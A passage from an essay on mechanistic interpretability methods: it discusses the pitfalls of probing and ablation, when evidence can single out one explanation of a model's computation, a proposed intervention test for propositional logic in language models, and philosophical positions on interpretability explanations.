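A failure on invented words or new wording is weaker evidence than a success, because the probe's training sentences may have been too narrow. Removing the direction a probe reads can also mislead, by making the model seem to use a feature it doesn't use or to ignore one it does. Suppose the model stores the verb form it needs as four numbers, for "is", "are", "was" and "were", and writes the verb with the largest number. The activation for "Today the key to the cabinet" is then $(1,0,0,0)$, and a probe for grammatical number reads the direction $\tfrac12(-1,1,-1,1)$. Removing that direction leaves $(\tfrac34,\tfrac14,-\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. The model still writes "is", so it seems not to use grammatical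 number. Swapping in the probe's value from "Yesterday the keys to the cabinet" gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, a tie between "is", "are" and "were", which shows that the model stores grammatical number together with tense.

Removing neurons can also damage a model's performance without removing the information being tested for. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their values barely varied between questions, so zeroing them had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed rather than information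 about a particular capital.

### When evidence can single out one explanation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a general framework for such comparisons. A researcher has to declare three things: a set of questions about the model, a class of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The questions may concern ordinary runs or interventions. The error of an explanation $e$ is

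$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mu$ gives the probability of asking each question $q$, $q(\mathfrak C)$ is the true answer for the network $\mathfrak C$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ implies, and $D$ measures the difference between these two answers. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

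Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case, equal to $1-L_\mu$ when the questions are equally likely swaps and a wrong output counts as an error of 1. Probe accuracy is another, in which the questions are about labels and the allowed explanations are linear maps. That task may well have a unique solution, but the solution is only the best probe, not an account of what the model does. *The Dead Salmons* treats this mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed as a separate problem from a tie between explanations.

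Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, those with zero error. An explanation that answers every question on a long list correctly also answers every question on a shorter version correctly, so removing questions can't break a tie between perfect explanations. Allowing fewer explanations can break a tie, but then the remaining explanation is unique partly by assumption. For example, a favoured theory will always win if it is the only candidate.

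The guarantee does not cover imperfect explanations. Any short description of a language model is probably imperfect, and which one is best can depend on the mix of questions.

### Two pathways that each suffice

*The Dead Salmons* illustrates the framework with a tiny network. Its input $X$ is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, each copy $X$. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so it always equals $X$. An explanation is a list of the units that matter, and the researcher tests it by setting the units not on the list to 0.

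| Units in the explanation | Output in an ordinary run | Output when X = 0 and A is set to 1 | Output when X = 0 and B is set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| A only | X | 1 | 0 |
| B only | X | 0 | 1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *actual network* | X | 1 | 1 |

The explanations "A only", "B only" and "A and B" all fit ordinary runs perfectly. Preferring the smallest explanation rules out "A and B" but leaves the other two tied. No preference that treats the two units alike can break this tie, because swapping the units doesn't change the network. Setting each unit to 1 does separate the explanations, and the result supports "A and B".

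Removing one unit at a time would lead an experimenter to classify both A and B as present but unused, although together they produce the entire output. Setting A to 0 has no effect because B still carries the input, and setting B to 0 has no effect because A still carries it.

The interventions to try are obvious in this network. But in a large model, a backup pathway may operate only in some contexts, and *The Dead Salmons* describes finding the right interventions as an open problem.

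Yavuz looked for similar alternatives in three small language models, using two-step questions. In one, the final answer is Scar and the intermediate answer is Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question that asks only for the intermediate answer. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer.

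The models may still have had only one mechanism. The neurons' effects roughly added up, so if a model only slightly preferred the right answer, several small groups could each be enough to determine which answer it preferred. Separate subsets that worked were more common when the preference was weak (13 of 15 cases) than when it was strong (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also found that structurally different circuits can implement the same function, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

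### A test for propositions

The same approach can test whether a model combines the truth values of propositions. In a hypothetical experiment, a prompt contains two statements, $p$ and $q$, such as "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Spain", followed by a question about whether both are true, whether at least one is true, or whether exactly one is true. The researcher changes the part of the activation that encodes the truth of $p$, without changing the prompt, and measures how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no".

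If the model composes its verdict from the two truth values, changing $p$ from false to true should have these effects:

| Truth of q | "p and q" | "p or q" | "exactly one of p and q" |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | no → yes | yes → yes | yes → no |
| false | no → no | no → yes | no → yes |

The main rival is a model that gives each statement a plausibility score and adds the two. Its preference for "yes" would be

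$$m(p,q)=a(p)+b(q)$$

so changing $p$ from false to true adds $a(\text{true})-a(\text{false})$, whatever $q$ is. Such a model can still give every correct verdict on "and" and "or", just as a model that only counts true parts could produce the results that Bao and colleagues got for these words. This is why the third question matters. For "exactly one", making $p$ true should raise the preference for "yes" when $q$ is false and lower it when $q$ is true. No sum of separate scores can do both.

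If a model is asked whether exactly one of two statements is true, it could answer correctly by counting the true statements and checking whether the total is 1. This method combines the truth values, but it doesn't require the model to track which statement is true. Asking whether the first statement is true and the second false would test for that tracking, because the two cases with one true statement then have different answers.

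The statements should come before the question. In a model that processes text from left to right, the statements' activations are then identical for all three questions, so the researcher can make the same change to them each time. Before the intervention, the model must also answer all three questions correctly for all four combinations of truth values. Otherwise, an answer might fail to reverse only because the model can't do the task.

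The intervention itself also needs checking. It should reverse the model's verdict on $p$ by itself; otherwise, it has not changed what the model uses. It should not change the verdict on $q$ by itself, since a general signal that the text is unreliable could affect both. Changes of the same size in random directions should not produce the pattern, and neither should the same procedure in a network with random weights. The researcher should find the direction for truth using some topics and wordings, then test it on others, including statements in another language.

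Experiments should also control for the answer format. *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) reports that a model's judgement can remain readable from its activations even when its verdict changes, and that the disruption arises late in the network. Researchers should therefore intervene before the layers that prepare the answer, and repeat the test with the meanings of the answer labels reversed.

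Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the closest existing experiment in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave four models prompts such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is". They then changed one stated fact to change the answer, and copied activations between the two versions. In Qwen3-8B, the stated truth values had the most influence in early layers, the end of the formula in middle layers and the end of the question in late layers. This suggests that an intervention on $p$ should come fairly early, before the model has combined it with $q$.

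Chen and colleagues supplied the truth values in the prompt, so the models could track the words "True" and "False" without judging any claim about the world. They also measured movement towards the correct answer, whichever it was, which hides the reversal that the "exactly one" test is meant to detect. A suitable model may also be hard to find. In their results, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 63.9% of the prompts correctly, when guessing would give 50%, and got both versions right in 38.4% of pairs.

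### Two routes to the same answer

Models may also reach correct answers in different ways on different tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, studied tasks that combine two steps, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish, or finding a film's director and then that person's birth year. They applied the final output step of Llama 3 (3B) to activations from earlier layers to check whether the word for the intermediate result ranked highly. They used only examples where the model could do each step separately and also gave the right final answer.

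The intermediate word usually appeared before the answer when the task was to give opposites in Spanish, but the model got directors' birth years right without any visible trace of the director. Few examples fell in between. Across 12 tasks, the visibility of the intermediate step was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2=0.22$). The intermediate step was much less visible in tasks where a single shift could turn the input's embedding into the vector for the answer ($r^2=0.65$). Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the model goes directly from input to answer when it has learned such a shortcut in training.

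To check that the visible intermediate words mattered, they copied activations from a task that translated opposites into another language. This made the original Spanish answer less likely and the Spanish opposite of the other input word more likely, as expected if the copied activations contained that word's opposite. The evidence for the direct route is weaker, because an intermediate result could be present in a form that their method can't read. With a second decoding method, the relation to the embeddings fell to $r^2=0.30$. Still, inferring from correct birth years that the model must have identified the director assumes a step for which there is no evidence.

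Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, separately tested two abilities that understanding a nested phrase might involve. One task was to name the person described by a phrase such as "Amber's parent's friend", given a list of relationships among six people. The other was to write the structure of the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). Five language models from 2024 and 2025 averaged 79.8% on naming the person and 95.0% on writing the formula. The 32 human participants did better at naming the person (82.8%) than at writing the formula (71.1%).

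The models also got longer phrases than the people did, but the contrast remained when Evelo and colleagues compared them on phrases of the same length. Some of the contrast may come from the format, since people chose names from a menu but had to type the formulas. The formula task can also be easy for a model when the formula uses English words, because the model then only has to rearrange the phrase and add brackets, without consulting the list of relationships.

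Evelo and colleagues studied written answers, not activations, but their result suggests that even if a probe recovered friend(parent(amber)) perfectly, the model might not be using that structure to work out who the person is. To test this, researchers would need to intervene partway through the model's computation to replace Amber's parent with someone else, then check whether the model names that person's friend.

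### What to do about the remaining ties

Researchers disagree about what to conclude if several explanations survive every available test. Realists hold that there is one true account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's internal structure contains an "ur-explanation" of its behaviour. They call an explanation faithful if its intermediate states closely match the model's activations at each layer, so producing the same outputs is not enough.

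This is a much stricter standard than predicting behaviour, and it would rule out many rival explanations. But matching an algorithm's steps to lists of numbers requires a translation, and Sutter and colleagues prove that almost any algorithm that solves the task will match if any reversible translation is allowed. Realists therefore need a reason to prefer some translations over others. *The Dead Salmons* accepts that a true algorithm may exist, but argues that realists can claim to have found it only if the evidence singles it out.

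Others would choose among the remaining explanations by their explanatory virtues. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's list of accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. One virtue it defines mathematically is unification, which is high when an explanation makes separate observations predict one another. Suppose the number probe and the model's choice of verb are each wrong in 8% of sentences. If the errors were independent, both would occur in only 0.64% of sentences. If the model uses the number that the probe reads, the errors should coincide far more often, in up to 8% of sentences. An explanation that predicts this overlap deserves more credit than one in which the overlap is a coincidence.

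Simplicity is less reliable. *Evaluating Explanations* considers three measures of simplicity, which can rank the same explanations differently. In the network with two pathways, choosing the smallest explanation would have excluded the right one. Researchers can reasonably use explanatory virtues such as simplicity to decide which explanation to test first, but these virtues can't replace a test that distinguishes between the explanations.

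Pragmatists question whether there has to be a single correct explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) challenges the assumption that a network has one true division into parts, and argues that no level of description is the only mechanistic one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a related view from the philosophy of science, constructive empiricism. On this view, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder's features to predict and control a model without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts.

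Some pragmatists have practical reasons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards solving specific safety problems. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

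*The Dead Salmons* treats the choice of questions as pragmatic, but it holds that once a researcher has fixed the questions, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, which explanation fits best is a matter of fact. It also warns that a method can seem useful by chance if nobody compares it with a random network or reports its uncertainty.

This is the most defensible position for probing because it lets researchers judge which ties between explanations matter for their purpose. Someone who wants to detect false statements may not care whether a probe reads truth or a proxy for it, as long as the two match wherever the probe is used. But a researcher who claims that a model represents propositions has to test what that claim implies about negation, conjunction and inference, however they plan to use the probe.
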